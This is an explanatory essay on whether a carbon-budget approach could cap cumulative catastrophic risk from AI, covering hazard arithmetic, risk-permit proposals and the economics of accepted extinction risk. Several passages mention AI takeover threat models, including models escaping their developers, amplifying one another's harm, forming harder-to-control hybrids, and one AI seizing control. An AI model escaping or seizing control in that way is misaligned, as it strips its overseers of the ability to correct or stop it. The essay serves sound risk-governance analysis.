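# The carbon budget as a model for limiting catastrophic AI risk, and where the comparison fails

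## What is a carbon budget, and who has proposed something like it for AI risk?

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping global warming below a chosen level. Every country, company and household draws on the same total, and a tonne counts the same whoever emits it. Net emissions have to fall to about zero by the time the budget runs out, so policymakers have to decide how fast to use what remains and who gets to use it.

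Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed a similar budget for the risk of an AI catastrophe. The world would agree on the total risk it is willing to run, plan how to use that total over time, and divide it among AI developers. The idea is appealing because several developers are building increasingly capable systems at once, each largely decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and nobody is responsible for the total. Most of the difficulty lies in whether risk behaves enough like carbon for the same tool to work.

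### The carbon budget

The remaining carbon budget, the figure that matters for policy, is the net carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit from a stated date while keeping warming below a stated level with a stated likelihood. "Net" means after subtracting whatever people remove from the air. Scientists usually give the budget in GtCO2, or billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. Changing the date, temperature or likelihood changes the budget, sometimes by a lot. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that the budget for 1.5 °C, counted from the start of 2020, was 500 GtCO2 for a 50 percent chance of success and 300 GtCO2 for an 83 percent chance.

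The idea took hold in climate science in April 2009, when the journal *Nature* published two studies together. According to the news report *Save 'trillionth tonne' warn Oxford scientists* (2009), both found that the danger depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide accumulates over time, and much less on how fast people emit it in any short period. The first study, led by the Oxford physicist Myles Allen, estimated that emitting a total of one trillion tonnes of carbon (3,670 GtCO2) would most likely cause a peak warming of 2 °C, with a range of 1.3 to 3.9 °C. The timing of the emissions hardly changed this estimate. People had already emitted about half of that total since industrialization began.

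The second study, *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2°C* (Meinshausen et al., 2009), started from a temperature limit. More than 100 countries had already adopted a limit of 2 °C or lower, but nobody knew precisely what emissions it allowed. Meinshausen and colleagues calculated that emitting 1,000 GtCO2 between 2000 and 2050 would give a 25 percent chance of exceeding 2 °C, and that emitting 1,440 GtCO2 would give a 50 percent chance. The world had already emitted 234 GtCO2 between 2000 and 2006, nearly a quarter of the smaller budget.

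*The Carbon Logic* had specified a cumulative budget of 225 billion tonnes of carbon more than a decade before the 2009 work, according to a question-and-answer sheet on the second study from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The 2009 work supplied evidence that a cap on cumulative emissions would hold up better against scientific uncertainty than a cap on yearly emissions or on the concentration of gas in the air.

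A limit on total emissions is also stricter than the targets governments were then setting, which named a percentage cut by a certain date. A country can meet a target for 2050 and still emit an enormous amount before then. *How Much Should We Leave in the Ground?*, a *Guardian* column reprinted by Common Dreams, calculated what such a limit meant for fossil fuels. Known conventional reserves of coal, oil and gas held about 818 billion tonnes of carbon. Even on the more generous of the two *Nature* estimates, and ignoring every other greenhouse gas, people could only ever burn 61 percent of that carbon and stay within the limit.

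As a policy template, a carbon budget consists of a fixed total, a planned path for using it, and a division of it into shares. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *On the way to phasing out emissions* illustrates a path for the 1,000 GtCO2 total in which greenhouse gas emissions in 2050 are about 70 percent below their 1990 level and net carbon dioxide emissions stay near zero after that. Physics can't determine the shares, because the warming is the same whoever emits, so countries have to negotiate them.

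### Catastrophe and hazard

An AI version of the carbon budget needs something to replace tonnes. Catastrophe here means harm from AI on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The economist Li Gan, who models how a regulator might slow AI development, concentrates on loss of control. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) describes that loss as "absorbing", a term from probability theory for a state that a process can enter but never leave.

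The counterpart of the yearly emission rate is the hazard. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, defines it as the probability, per month, that the catastrophe strikes at a given moment, provided that the world has escaped it until then, and takes the approach from economic models of environmental catastrophe. The proviso is there because a final catastrophe can happen only once: the hazard in the twelfth month concerns only those histories in which the first eleven passed safely. Adding up the hazard over time gives the cumulative hazard, written H, and the probability P that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is

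P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718. The formula comes from multiplying chances of survival. To get through a year the world has to get through every short stretch of it, so the chances of surviving each stretch multiply together. As the stretches get shorter their product approaches e^(−H), and P is the remainder.

A hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of survival is then e^(−0.12), or about 0.89, and the probability of catastrophe, P, is about 11 percent. H and P are nearly equal when the hazard is this small, but the gap between them widens as it grows. *How to pace the US frontier* is a set of policy proposals that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in August 2026. It uses an illustrative 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed through its most dangerous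 18 months. Gan calculates that this corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386.

An AI risk budget is a cap on the total probability of catastrophe from AI that the world accepts over a stated period, across all developers. A budget of 10 percent would allow a cumulative hazard of about 0.105, which a steady hazard of 0.01 a month would use up in ten and a half months. The quantity being used up is probability, whereas in a carbon budget it is carbon dioxide. A carbon budget also has a probability attached, but that expresses how confident scientists are that a given tonnage will keep warming under the limit.

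### Proposals for a risk budget

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the broadest version of the idea in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord thinks that reducing this risk to zero is impossible and that trying to do so could be harmful. He argues that humanity must instead keep the total risk low across all future centuries by setting "a strict risk budget over our entire future". He treats this budget as a non-renewable resource that each generation should use sparingly.

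A finite risk budget can last forever if the risk per century falls fast enough. If existential risk stayed at 1 percent a century, humanity could expect to last only another hundred centuries on average. But if it started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent, and so on, the risks would never add up to more than 10 percent, so the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would stay above 90 percent. Ord's budget covers all existential risks, including those from AI, and is shared among generations. It doesn't include a rule for dividing risk between two companies working in the same year.

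Four years earlier, *Risk Contracts*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong subtitled "A Crackpot Idea to Save the World", had proposed dividing the risk among people through permits to endanger the world, which they could trade like permits to emit carbon dioxide. Somebody who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could do so after buying enough budget. In the post's sample rules, a holder begins with a 5 × 10^(−12) chance of destroying the world, or one in 200 billion. For every action, the holder subtracts the probability that it destroys the world, and the balance must never fall below zero. A holder who transfers budget to somebody else must first deduct the chance that the recipient breaks the rules, because a breach counts the same as destroying the world.

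The same rules apply to anyone who creates a new intelligent agent, and the author had AI in mind. If an AI builds a successor, which builds another in turn, each successor would get a smaller budget than the AI that built it. The author assumes that each unit of safety work cuts the danger from a successor by a constant factor, say half. If each AI also passes on a constant fraction of its budget, each generation needs a fixed amount more safety work than the one before, and the total grows with the square of the number of generations. If the first generation needs one unit of work, the second two and the third three, ten generations would need 55 units in total and a hundred would need 5,050.

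In the discussion under the post, the author explained why individual judgment would not be enough. Each person might think a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying the world was worth taking for a huge personal gain. If a thousand people took that risk, one after another, the world would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving. The author suggested granting every human alive in 2016 a risk budget of 10^(−15), or roughly seven in a million for the whole world. Readers objected to the measurement, to the subtraction and to charging people for dangers already survived. Still, this proposal is the closest of them to a carbon budget, because it has a total, shares and a market. It has no planned path, because the sample rules don't limit how quickly holders may spend their budgets.

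The proposal that borrows most explicitly from climate policy is the Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an undated page on a website about "delegation risk", the risk that comes with handing work over to AI systems. It recommends setting the total risk budget first, as a matter of policy, then dividing it, letting organisations trade their shares, bringing in outside auditors, and tightening the total as safety methods improve. It also suggests that organisations cap their risk in dollars per month, which suits ordinary losses better than extinction. Of the proposals that borrow from climate policy, this one deserves the least weight. According to the Delegation Risk Framework's *About This Site*, Ozzie Gooen was the main author, with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The whole site took a few days to make, and Gooen presents it as exploratory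 writing that may contain invented details. At least one detail is wrong, because the page gives the budget for 1.5 °C as about 400 GtCO2 from 2023, which is the Intergovernmental Panel's figure for a two-in-three chance counted from 2020. Researchers who updated the estimate in 2023 found 250 GtCO2 left for an even chance. The page illustrates how a full carbon-budget system might look in AI policy, but it contains no evidence that such a system would work.

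Specialists in risk management use the word "budget" more narrowly. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask each AI developer to state a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed. The developer can treat this tolerance as a budget and divide it among different capabilities. A developer that wants to focus on coding, for example, might allot more of its budget to the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks and less to other dangers. The team would prefer that regulators set the tolerance, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft accidents. In early 2025, they found that no AI developer had explicitly set one. Their example tolerances are annual, such as at most a 10 percent chance per year that an AI model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. These limits therefore renew each year, unlike a carbon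 budget.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, apply the term at a smaller scale still, to the parts of a single AI system. Their CENTRY framework monitors a system in use and estimates how much of its risk comes from its datasets, its hardware and its models. Risk here means expected harm, the harm of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Each part has its own budget, and the three add up to the total for the system:

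B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M)

Banerjee and Raju also require each part to stay within its own limit, because a system could otherwise stay within B by offsetting a dangerous dataset with unused allowance for hardware. They describe the split as an approximation for practical use and do not claim that the three sources of risk are independent. The budget applies to the level of risk at each moment, so a system that uses its full allowance today has the same allowance tomorrow.

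No government or AI developer is known to have adopted a cumulative budget for catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project has suggested that the US government hold each leading AI company below 1 percent existential risk a month. This remains a proposal, and it would limit the rate of risk but would not cap the total.

Anyone drafting a cumulative budget for AI risk would have to deal with three differences between carbon and AI risk. People can measure emissions but can only estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. The catastrophe would also either happen or not, rather than building up by fractions of a degree as warming does. Finally, a world that has emitted too much can remove some of the carbon dioxide from the air, but it cannot undo an extinction or a permanent loss of control.

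## What fixes the total?

Climate scientists can calculate a carbon budget because long-term warming is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the main statistics from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Doubling total emissions roughly doubles the warming, so a temperature limit implies a limit on the total tonnes emitted.

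### Why timing hardly matters

This proportionality holds because two effects roughly cancel. The first is that carbon dioxide traps less extra heat the more of it there already is, so raising its concentration from 300 to 400 parts per million has a bigger effect than raising it from 500 to 600. The second is that more of each later tonne stays in the air. The oceans and the land absorb part of what people emit (a little over half in 2025, going by the figures in *Global Carbon Budget 2026*), but that share shrinks as emissions pile up and the planet warms. According to UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025*, the weakening of these sinks by climate change accounts for 8 percent of the rise in carbon dioxide concentration since 1960.

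The timing of emissions is almost irrelevant because of another near-cancellation. The oceans warm slowly, which delays some of the warming from past emissions. They also keep absorbing carbon dioxide after people stop emitting it, which reduces the heat that the atmosphere traps. Once net emissions reach zero, these two effects approximately offset each other, and the temperature stays roughly level for decades. A tonne emitted in 1990 and a tonne emitted in 2020 therefore add nearly the same amount to the temperature in 2050.

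Methane traps heat more efficiently than carbon dioxide but fades after a few decades, as the climate scientists Konstantin Weber, Reto Knutti and Cyril Brunner explain in Carbon Brief's *Why tough methane cuts are crucial for keeping warming ‘well-below’ 2C* (2026). Its contribution to warming depends on recent emissions, so we can't deduct a tonne of methane from a lifetime total as we can a tonne of carbon dioxide. Any exchange rate between the two gases holds only for a chosen number of years. The carbon budget avoids this problem by counting only carbon dioxide and setting aside part of the temperature limit for everything else.

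### From degrees to tonnes

The calculation has five terms. For a limit of 1.5 °C above the average for 1850 to 1900, Forster and colleagues use these central values:

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Past warming | Warming that people have caused so far, averaged over 2016 to 2025 | 1.24 °C |
| TCRE (transient climate response to cumulative emissions) | Warming per unit of cumulative carbon dioxide | 0.45 °C per 1,000 GtCO2 |
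| Warming still to come | Further warming from past carbon dioxide after emissions stop | zero |
| Other gases | Future warming from everything except carbon dioxide | 0.10 °C |
| Earth system feedbacks | Effects that the other terms miss, such as carbon from thawing permafrost | 7 GtCO2 |

Subtracting the warming terms from the limit leaves the warming that future carbon dioxide may cause:

1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16 °C

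Dividing by the TCRE converts it into tonnes:

0.16 ÷ 0.45 × 1,000 ≈ 360 GtCO2

The past warming is a ten-year average, so the 360 GtCO2 is measured from the middle of that decade. People emitted 213 GtCO2 between then and the end of 2025. Subtracting that and the 7 GtCO2 for feedbacks leaves about 140 GtCO2. The published figure is 130 GtCO2 from the start of 2026, for a 50 percent likelihood of staying below 1.5 °C. The difference comes from rounding, since 0.01 °C corresponds to about 22 GtCO2, or half a year of emissions.

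At the 2025 rate of about 42 GtCO2 a year, the world would use up this budget in a little over three years. The temperature wouldn't necessarily cross 1.5 °C at that moment, because other gases and delayed warming also affect when it does. Forster and colleagues extrapolate from the current level and rate of human-caused warming and expect it to reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

### How soft the number is

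The budget is what remains after subtracting one large number from another, so a modest error in either can be larger than the budget itself. One source of error is the estimate for emissions other than CO2. The central estimate assumes that between 2020 and 2050 people cut methane emissions by about 50 percent, nitrous oxide by about 20 percent and sulfur dioxide by about 80 percent. Cutting sulfur dioxide warms the planet, because it forms particles that reflect sunlight. Forster and colleagues find that the budget could be around 200 GtCO2 higher or lower, depending on how much the world reduces these other emissions. If the central estimate is 130 GtCO2, the actual budget could be 330 GtCO2, or the world could already have exceeded it by 70 GtCO2.

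Weber, Knutti and Brunner found that even if countries meet their most ambitious net-zero targets, peak warming exceeds 1.85 °C unless methane emissions fall. A government could therefore account for its carbon dioxide perfectly and still miss the temperature limit.

Scientists have also revised the total repeatedly. The Intergovernmental Panel's figure was 500 GtCO2, counted from 2020, and six years later the figure had dropped by 370 GtCO2 to 130. Emissions account for about 250 of that drop, and revisions to the estimate account for the other third. Most of the revision, around 100 GtCO2, comes from better models of the cooling particles, which offset more warming than scientists had thought. A newer set of emissions scenarios reduced the total by another 10 or so, and higher estimates of past warming reduced it by a few tens more.

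Revisions can also increase the remaining budget. The 2025 estimate was the same as the latest one, 130 GtCO2, even though the world emitted about 42 GtCO2 in the year between them. According to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026), the latest reassessment found that human-caused warming had risen less than expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. Someone who followed only the headline figure might have concluded that those emissions had not used up any of the budget.

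A second estimate came out in November 2026. The Global Carbon Project, an international team that tracks where the world's carbon goes, announced in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* that the remaining budget for 1.5 °C was 150 GtCO2. しんぶん赤旗's *「１．５度目標」守るには* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, describes this as the amount people can emit from the start of 2027. The first estimate, 130 GtCO2, counts from the start of 2026. The Global Carbon Project expects emissions of 43.3 GtCO2 in 2026, which would leave about 87 GtCO2 of the first estimate at the start of 2027, over 60 GtCO2 less than the second.

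Averaging probably explains the gap. Deducting only emissions from the Intergovernmental Panel's 500 GtCO2 leaves about 207 GtCO2 at the start of 2027. The midpoint between 207 and 87 is 147, which rounds to 150. The same calculation a year earlier gives 169, and the Global Carbon Project's figure that year, as UC Davis reported, was 170. The team appears to give equal weight to an old estimate and a new one. If so, the newer number is the more cautious of the two in use, and the disagreement is mostly about whether to accept the revisions described above.

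The carbon budget is still useful despite these problems. Estimates of the time left range from two years to nearly four, all well short of twenty. The uncertainty also matters less for higher limits, where the same error of 200 GtCO2 is a smaller fraction of the total.

### What people choose

The TCRE comes from physics and the figure for past warming comes from observation, but people choose the temperature limit. In its 2025 edition, the Global Carbon Project gave budgets of 170 GtCO2 for 1.5 °C, 525 GtCO2 for 1.7 °C and 1,055 GtCO2 for 2 °C, so raising the limit by half a degree multiplied the total by about six. Physics does not establish 1.5 °C as the limit of tolerable warming. Governments wrote it into the Paris Agreement in 2015, alongside "well below" 2 °C, after years of argument in which low-lying island states pressed for the lower number.

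People also choose the likelihood of staying within the limit. For a 50 percent likelihood of staying within 1.5 °C, the remaining budget is 130 GtCO2, but for 83 percent Climate Change Tracker gives only 30 GtCO2, which the world was due to use up during 2026. The smaller budget corresponds to a climate that warms more for each tonne emitted, with a TCRE of about 0.64 °C per 1,000 GtCO2 instead of 0.45. The 83 percent covers only the uncertainty in the TCRE. When Forster and colleagues add the uncertainty in delayed warming, other gases and feedbacks, some of the stricter budgets fall below zero.

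The assumed cuts in other gases are a less visible choice. Whether those cuts happen depends on what farmers, gas companies and shipping lines do over the next 25 years, and the published budget is calculated on the assumption that they will make large cuts.

### Choosing a total for AI

AI has no equivalent of the TCRE. Nobody has found a constant that converts a month of development, or the training of one large model, into a fixed amount of danger. An AI risk budget doesn't need such a constant to set the total, because its cap is itself a probability of catastrophe. But that leaves its drafters very little to calculate. It would be like choosing between a 50 and an 83 percent chance of staying within a temperature limit without knowing how many tonnes of carbon dioxide each allows.

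The carbon total depends partly on a judgement by governments, which could have chosen 1.4 °C or 1.8 °C instead of 1.5 °C. Once they agree on a temperature limit and a likelihood of staying within it, the tonnage follows from measurements they can't negotiate, such as the TCRE, although they may still argue about who gets to emit. By contrast, if governments agreed to run a 2 percent risk of an AI catastrophe, they would still have to work out what that allowed any developer to do.

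They would also have to justify choosing 2 percent rather than 1 or 10 percent. Economists have tried to derive an acceptable figure from the benefits of AI, with the same methods they use to estimate how much danger people will accept for higher pay.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner who decides on behalf of humanity. They ask how much extinction risk from transformative AI this planner would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. They define transformative AI as AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans do. They expect such AI to take over the important decisions, partly because firms that kept slower humans in charge would lose to firms that didn't, and they expect the takeover to be irreversible. If the AI's goals fit human flourishing, the economy grows about as fast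 as the stock of computing hardware, which they estimate grows 20 to 30 percent a year. If the AI's goals don't fit, humanity may go extinct, either at once or later.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, even if it were already low. If the risk cannot be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. These results hold across a wide range of assumptions, with one exception, which they credit to the economist Charles Jones. If human well-being can rise without limit as people get richer, a sufficiently rich future can outweigh almost any chance of extinction.

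### Growth against extinction

Jones's own model, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), is simple enough to work through, and it shows why that exception matters so much. Society uses AI for some number of years and then stops for good. While it uses AI, consumption grows at a rate g, and there is a constant hazard δ of extinction. Carrying on for one more year is worthwhile as long as

g ÷ δ > v

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at about 6 today, based on how much Americans pay to reduce their risk of dying. With growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent a year, g ÷ δ is 10, so society should start. As people get richer, though, they have more to lose and less use for extra money. The value v rises, and society should stop when it reaches 10.

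How fast v rises depends on how well-being responds to consumption. Let c be consumption, with today's level equal to 1. In one version of the model, well-being is 6 + ln(c), which rises more and more slowly but has no upper limit. In another, it is 7 − 1/c, which also starts at 6 but can never exceed 7. Economists often regard a curve like the second as closer to how people behave. The table gives the resulting totals and adds a case with 20 percent growth, the low end of Growiec and Prettner's range.

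| Well-being as people get richer | Growth per year | Hazard per year | Years of AI use | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises without limit | 10% | 1% | 40 | 33% |
| Rises without limit | 20% | 1% | 70 | 50% |
| Approaches a ceiling | 10% | 1% | 4.5 | 4% |
| Approaches a ceiling | 20% | 1% | 5.5 | 5% |
| Either | 10% | 2% | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, consumption grows 55-fold and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. In the third row, the growth rate and the hazard are the same, but society stops after four and a half years. Doubling the growth rate barely changes that stopping time, because extra consumption adds little when well-being has a ceiling. But doubling the hazard lowers g ÷ δ to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start.

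The ceiling also limits how much risk is worth accepting in a single gamble. If AI offered infinite wealth but carried one immediate risk of extinction, well-being would rise from 6 to 7 at most, and the gamble would be worth taking only if the risk were below one in seven, or about 14 percent. Without a ceiling, any risk short of certainty would be acceptable. I doubt many people would endorse that conclusion, but it follows directly from a curve that economists commonly use.

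Jones also considers AI that lengthens lives, which loosens the limit considerably. Extra money is a poor substitute for being alive, but extra years of life can directly offset the years that extinction would take away. If only the expected number of years matters, someone with 40 years left should accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death in exchange for 80 equally good years if they survive. That reasoning counts only the people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and those generations gain nothing from their ancestors' longer lives. Toby Ord's version of a risk budget, which covers humanity's whole future, would give them most of the weight.

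These models are useful for showing what an acceptable total depends on, but they can't determine that total. Reasonable assumptions give answers anywhere from zero to a half, and the answer is most sensitive to the shape of a curve at levels of wealth that nobody has experienced. The hazard is also an input, so whoever runs the model has to estimate it first. A disputed input can decide whether there should be an AI risk budget at all, whereas in the carbon budget it changes the total by a few years of emissions.

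### Weighing each risk against its benefit

The same models support a more basic objection, that a fixed total is the wrong tool. In Jones's calculation, the acceptable risk is a result that depends on AI's benefits. Fixing it in advance would lead to the wrong decision in many cases. A cap of 5 percent would let developers run a 4 percent risk of extinction for slightly better advertising, and it would forbid a 6 percent risk even if the project were certain to prevent a pandemic with a greater than 6 percent chance of killing everyone. On this view, regulators should drop the total and judge whether each project's benefits justify its dangers.

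Climate economists have argued for decades about how to set the total. William Nordhaus built DICE, a widely used model that weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. In 2018 he found that the best policy would let warming reach about 3.5 °C by 2100. Two years later, *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, by Martin Hänsel and colleagues, updated the model's climate science, damage estimates and treatment of future generations, and found that the United Nations targets could be the best policy. Setting the total by weighing costs and benefits still depended on judgement, but the judgement was now in the model's inputs, where fewer people could see it.

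The usual reply to the objection is that developers need a common cap because many of them are taking risks at once and can't coordinate. Part of the problem is that a developer keeps much of the profit from a dangerous project while everyone shares the danger. The thousand risk-takers in *Risk Contracts* are the extreme case. But this reply doesn't quite answer the objection, because a regulator could require each developer to count the danger to everybody. Economists would normally do that by charging for the harm, as a carbon tax does.

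There is also a theoretical reason to prefer a charge to a cap. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that when regulators don't know how much compliance will cost, a cap works better if each extra unit of the activity does much more harm than the last, and a charge works better if each extra unit does about the same harm. Extinction risk belongs with the second kind, because going from 10 to 11 percent adds as much expected loss as going from 1 to 2 percent.

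A charge for the expected harm would be too large for any company to pay in advance or any court to collect afterwards. If each American life is worth 10 million dollars, which is near the low end of what US agencies use, a 1 percent risk of killing all 340 million Americans has an expected cost of 34 trillion dollars. That is roughly what the US economy produces in a year, and it leaves out the other 96 percent of humanity. The regulator could subtract the project's benefits to the public from the charge, but it would then be judging each project directly, and the charge would serve no purpose.

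Judging projects one at a time can also allow too much total risk, even if each developer's accounting is honest. Suppose that the benefits of transformative AI would justify a 3 percent risk of extinction, and that each of five developers has a project with an independent 1 percent risk. Every project passes the test on its own. If all five go ahead, the risks mostly add up, to about 4.9 percent, but the benefits overlap, because five nearly identical systems bring the world little more than one would. A developer who considers itself more careful than its rivals may even decide that joining the race makes the world safer, and all five can believe this.

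Case-by-case weighing would work if the regulator counted the overlap and credited the second project only with what it adds to the first. But this would require somebody to know about every project in the world, keep a running sum of the risks, and refuse the next project when the sum is too high. The regulator would then, in effect, be enforcing a total.

The better case for a cap is therefore about enforcement, and it still allows governments to use cost-benefit analysis to set the cap's level. They could weigh the benefits of AI once, for the world as a whole, and then hold developers to the result. The hard part is deciding when to reconsider the cap. If AI turns out to be better at curing disease than anyone expected, the models above imply that the cap should rise, and developers will always be able to argue that AI has exceeded expectations. When climate scientists cut the carbon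 budget by 100 GtCO2, new models of cooling particles gave them a reason that outsiders could check. A government that raised its AI risk budget from 2 to 3 percent would find it much harder to show that it was responding to new evidence and not just to pressure from developers.

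## Do risks add up the way tonnes do?

A carbon ledger needs only addition, and how the entries are grouped doesn't matter, since seven loads of one tonne warm the planet as much as one load of seven. Probabilities don't behave like this, and the simplest way to see why is to try to keep a ledger of them.

### Seven pulls of the trigger

The proposal for tradeable permits to endanger the world relies on such a ledger. One reader objected by applying its subtraction rule to Russian roulette, with a six-chambered revolver and a fresh spin of the cylinder before every pull. Each pull carries a 1/6 chance of death. A player who starts with a balance of 1 can afford six pulls, and a seventh would bring the total charge to 7/6, or about 117 percent. No probability can exceed 100 percent. The true chance of dying somewhere in the seven pulls is

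1 − (5/6)^7 ≈ 0.72

so the player has a 28 percent chance of surviving a game that the ledger treats as worse than certain death.

The error begins with the second pull, which can kill only a player who survived the first. It therefore adds 5/6 × 1/6, or 5/36, to the chance of death, but the rule counts it as the full 1/6. The total also depends on how the player describes the game. Seven pulls add up to 7/6 if they are counted as separate events, but only 0.72 if they are counted as one. Under this rule, an AI developer could use less of its budget by reporting a year of model releases as one project.

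The proposal's author replied that the error is negligible for small probabilities. That is true as long as the total is small, not just each entry. A hundred independent risks of 1 percent add up to 100 percent, but the chance that at least one of them comes true is 63 percent. As a rule of thumb, the sum of many small independent risks is too high by about half its square. A sum of 2 percent means a true risk of about 1.98 percent, and a sum of 10 percent means about 9.5 percent. The proposal's permits covered risks so small that the difference would be negligible. Plain addition would be badly wrong in a scenario like the AI Futures Project's, which has a 75 percent chance of takeover.

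Risks of any size can be added exactly if each risk p is recorded as −ln(1 − p) instead of p. This works because chances of survival multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. One pull of the trigger then adds −ln(5/6), or 0.182, and seven add 1.276. Converting back gives 1 − e^(−1.276), or 0.72, which is the correct overall risk. Treating the seven pulls as one event also gives 1.276, so the total doesn't depend on how the pulls are grouped. This total is the cumulative hazard, H, which Gan adds up month by month over the development of AI. Whoever drafts an AI risk budget would convert the cap from a probability into a hazard once, and could then add hazards from that point on.

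### From one company to five

Correct arithmetic doesn't stop small risks from growing into a large one. At a steady hazard of 0.01 a month, one company runs an 11 percent risk of catastrophe over a year. Five such companies, if their failures are independent, accumulate a hazard of 5 × 0.12 = 0.60 between them:

1 − e^(−0.60) ≈ 0.45

With ten companies, the chance would be 70 percent. Each company would still be within the AI Futures Project's suggested limit of 1 percent a month, which doesn't restrict the number of companies or months. A company could even double its allowance by splitting in two, whereas a steelmaker that split in two would emit the same carbon dioxide as before.

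A monthly ceiling on the whole industry's hazard stops risk from growing with the number of companies, but risk still accumulates over time. In Gan's scenario the ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and development may last up to 30 months. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, H would reach 1.476 and the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly more than the 75 percent that the scenario assumes for 18 months of unregulated development. One of Gan's policies stays within the same ceiling with a total risk of only 8 percent, because it devotes the first year to safety research and the hazard reaches the ceiling only at the end.

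The five companies add equal amounts of hazard, but each adds less to the probability of catastrophe than the one before. The first raises it from zero to 11.3 percent. The second adds 10 percentage points and the fifth adds only 7, because by then there is already a 38 percent chance that one of the other four causes the catastrophe. With carbon, each tonne adds nearly the same warming as the last. Because a given amount of hazard adds less probability when the existing risk is higher, every company has a reason to present itself as the last to arrive. A ledger of hazard removes that advantage by recording 0.12 for each company, whatever order they came in.

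### When failures come together

The figure of 45 percent is correct only if each company's failure is independent of the others'. That is doubtful, because the companies build their systems in similar ways. The online essay *marginal risk is bs* compares independent failures to separate coin flips, but points out that with AI the coins may all land the same way, if the danger depends on whether the shared technology is safe at all.

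Suppose that five models each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so depends on how their failures are related:

| Relation between the five failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two models ever fail in the same future | 5% |
| The failures are independent | 4.9% |
| Half of each model's risk comes from a flaw that all five share | 3.0% |
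| All five fail together or none does | 1% |

The total risk can be at most the sum, 5 percent. In 10,000 equally likely futures, each of the five models would cause a catastrophe in 100. Adding the risks gives 500 futures, but this counts a future twice if two models would cause a catastrophe in it. Overlap can therefore only lower the number of catastrophic futures, to as few as 100 if all five models would cause a catastrophe in the same ones. Statisticians call this limit the union bound, and it holds however the failures depend on each other.

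Adding probabilities is safer in one respect than adding hazards, as the repaired ledger does, because it never understates the total risk of harms that a single model causes, provided that the individual entries are right. Adding hazards is exact when failures are independent, but gives a slightly low total when they exclude each other, which could happen if the first AI to seize control stopped all the others from doing so. For small budgets the two methods give almost the same answer, and dependence between failures matters far more than the choice of method. For the five companies with an 11 percent risk each, the total could be anywhere from 11 to 57 percent, depending on how their failures are related.

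A regulator could accept the upper bound and treat the excess as a safety margin, but it might then direct its effort to the wrong place. If all five models share one flaw, closing four of the companies cuts the sum from 5 percent to 1 percent but leaves the true risk unchanged. Only fixing the flaw would help, and a fix at one company would do little until the other four adopted it. Carbon budgets don't have this problem, because closing four of five identical power stations removes four-fifths of their emissions.

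### Harms that no single model causes

The upper bound covers only catastrophes that one model would cause by itself, but some catastrophes might need several models. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe models that escape from different companies and amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or trade code and strategies until they form hybrids that are harder to control than any original. A human attacker could also combine two models with different strengths and do more damage than either would allow alone.

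If five companies' models each carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and there is a further 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that happens only because several of them interact, the total risk could be 7 percent. Accurate assessments of the five models would still add up to only 5 percent, because each company tested its own model and no model poses the interaction risk by itself.

Current testing would probably miss it as well. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in their review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, that most assessments examine models in isolation and that methods for testing several AI systems together remain underdeveloped. Banerjee and Raju's formal framework has the same gap, because their risk budget covers only the parts of one AI system. They note that interactions among several systems would need extra terms, which they leave out of what they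 call a first approximation. The number of terms would grow quickly, since five models form ten pairs and ten models form 45, not counting groups of three or more.

Companies can also raise each other's risk even if their models never interact. More developers mean more competition, which may push all of them to take bigger chances, so a new entrant could increase the risk from companies already counted. Interaction might also lower the total, for instance if one company's AI helped to catch another's after it escaped. In both cases, the amount of risk to count for one company depends on what the others are doing. By contrast, the warming from a tonne of German carbon dioxide doesn't depend on how fiercely German and Chinese manufacturers compete.

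Climate scientists set aside part of the temperature limit for methane and other gases. As a partial remedy, a regulator could likewise reserve part of an AI risk budget for interactions and divide only the rest among companies. With a cap of 5 percent and a reserve of 2 percent, the companies would have 3 percent to share. The size of the reserve would be close to a guess, but having no reserve would mean assuming that interactions add no risk.

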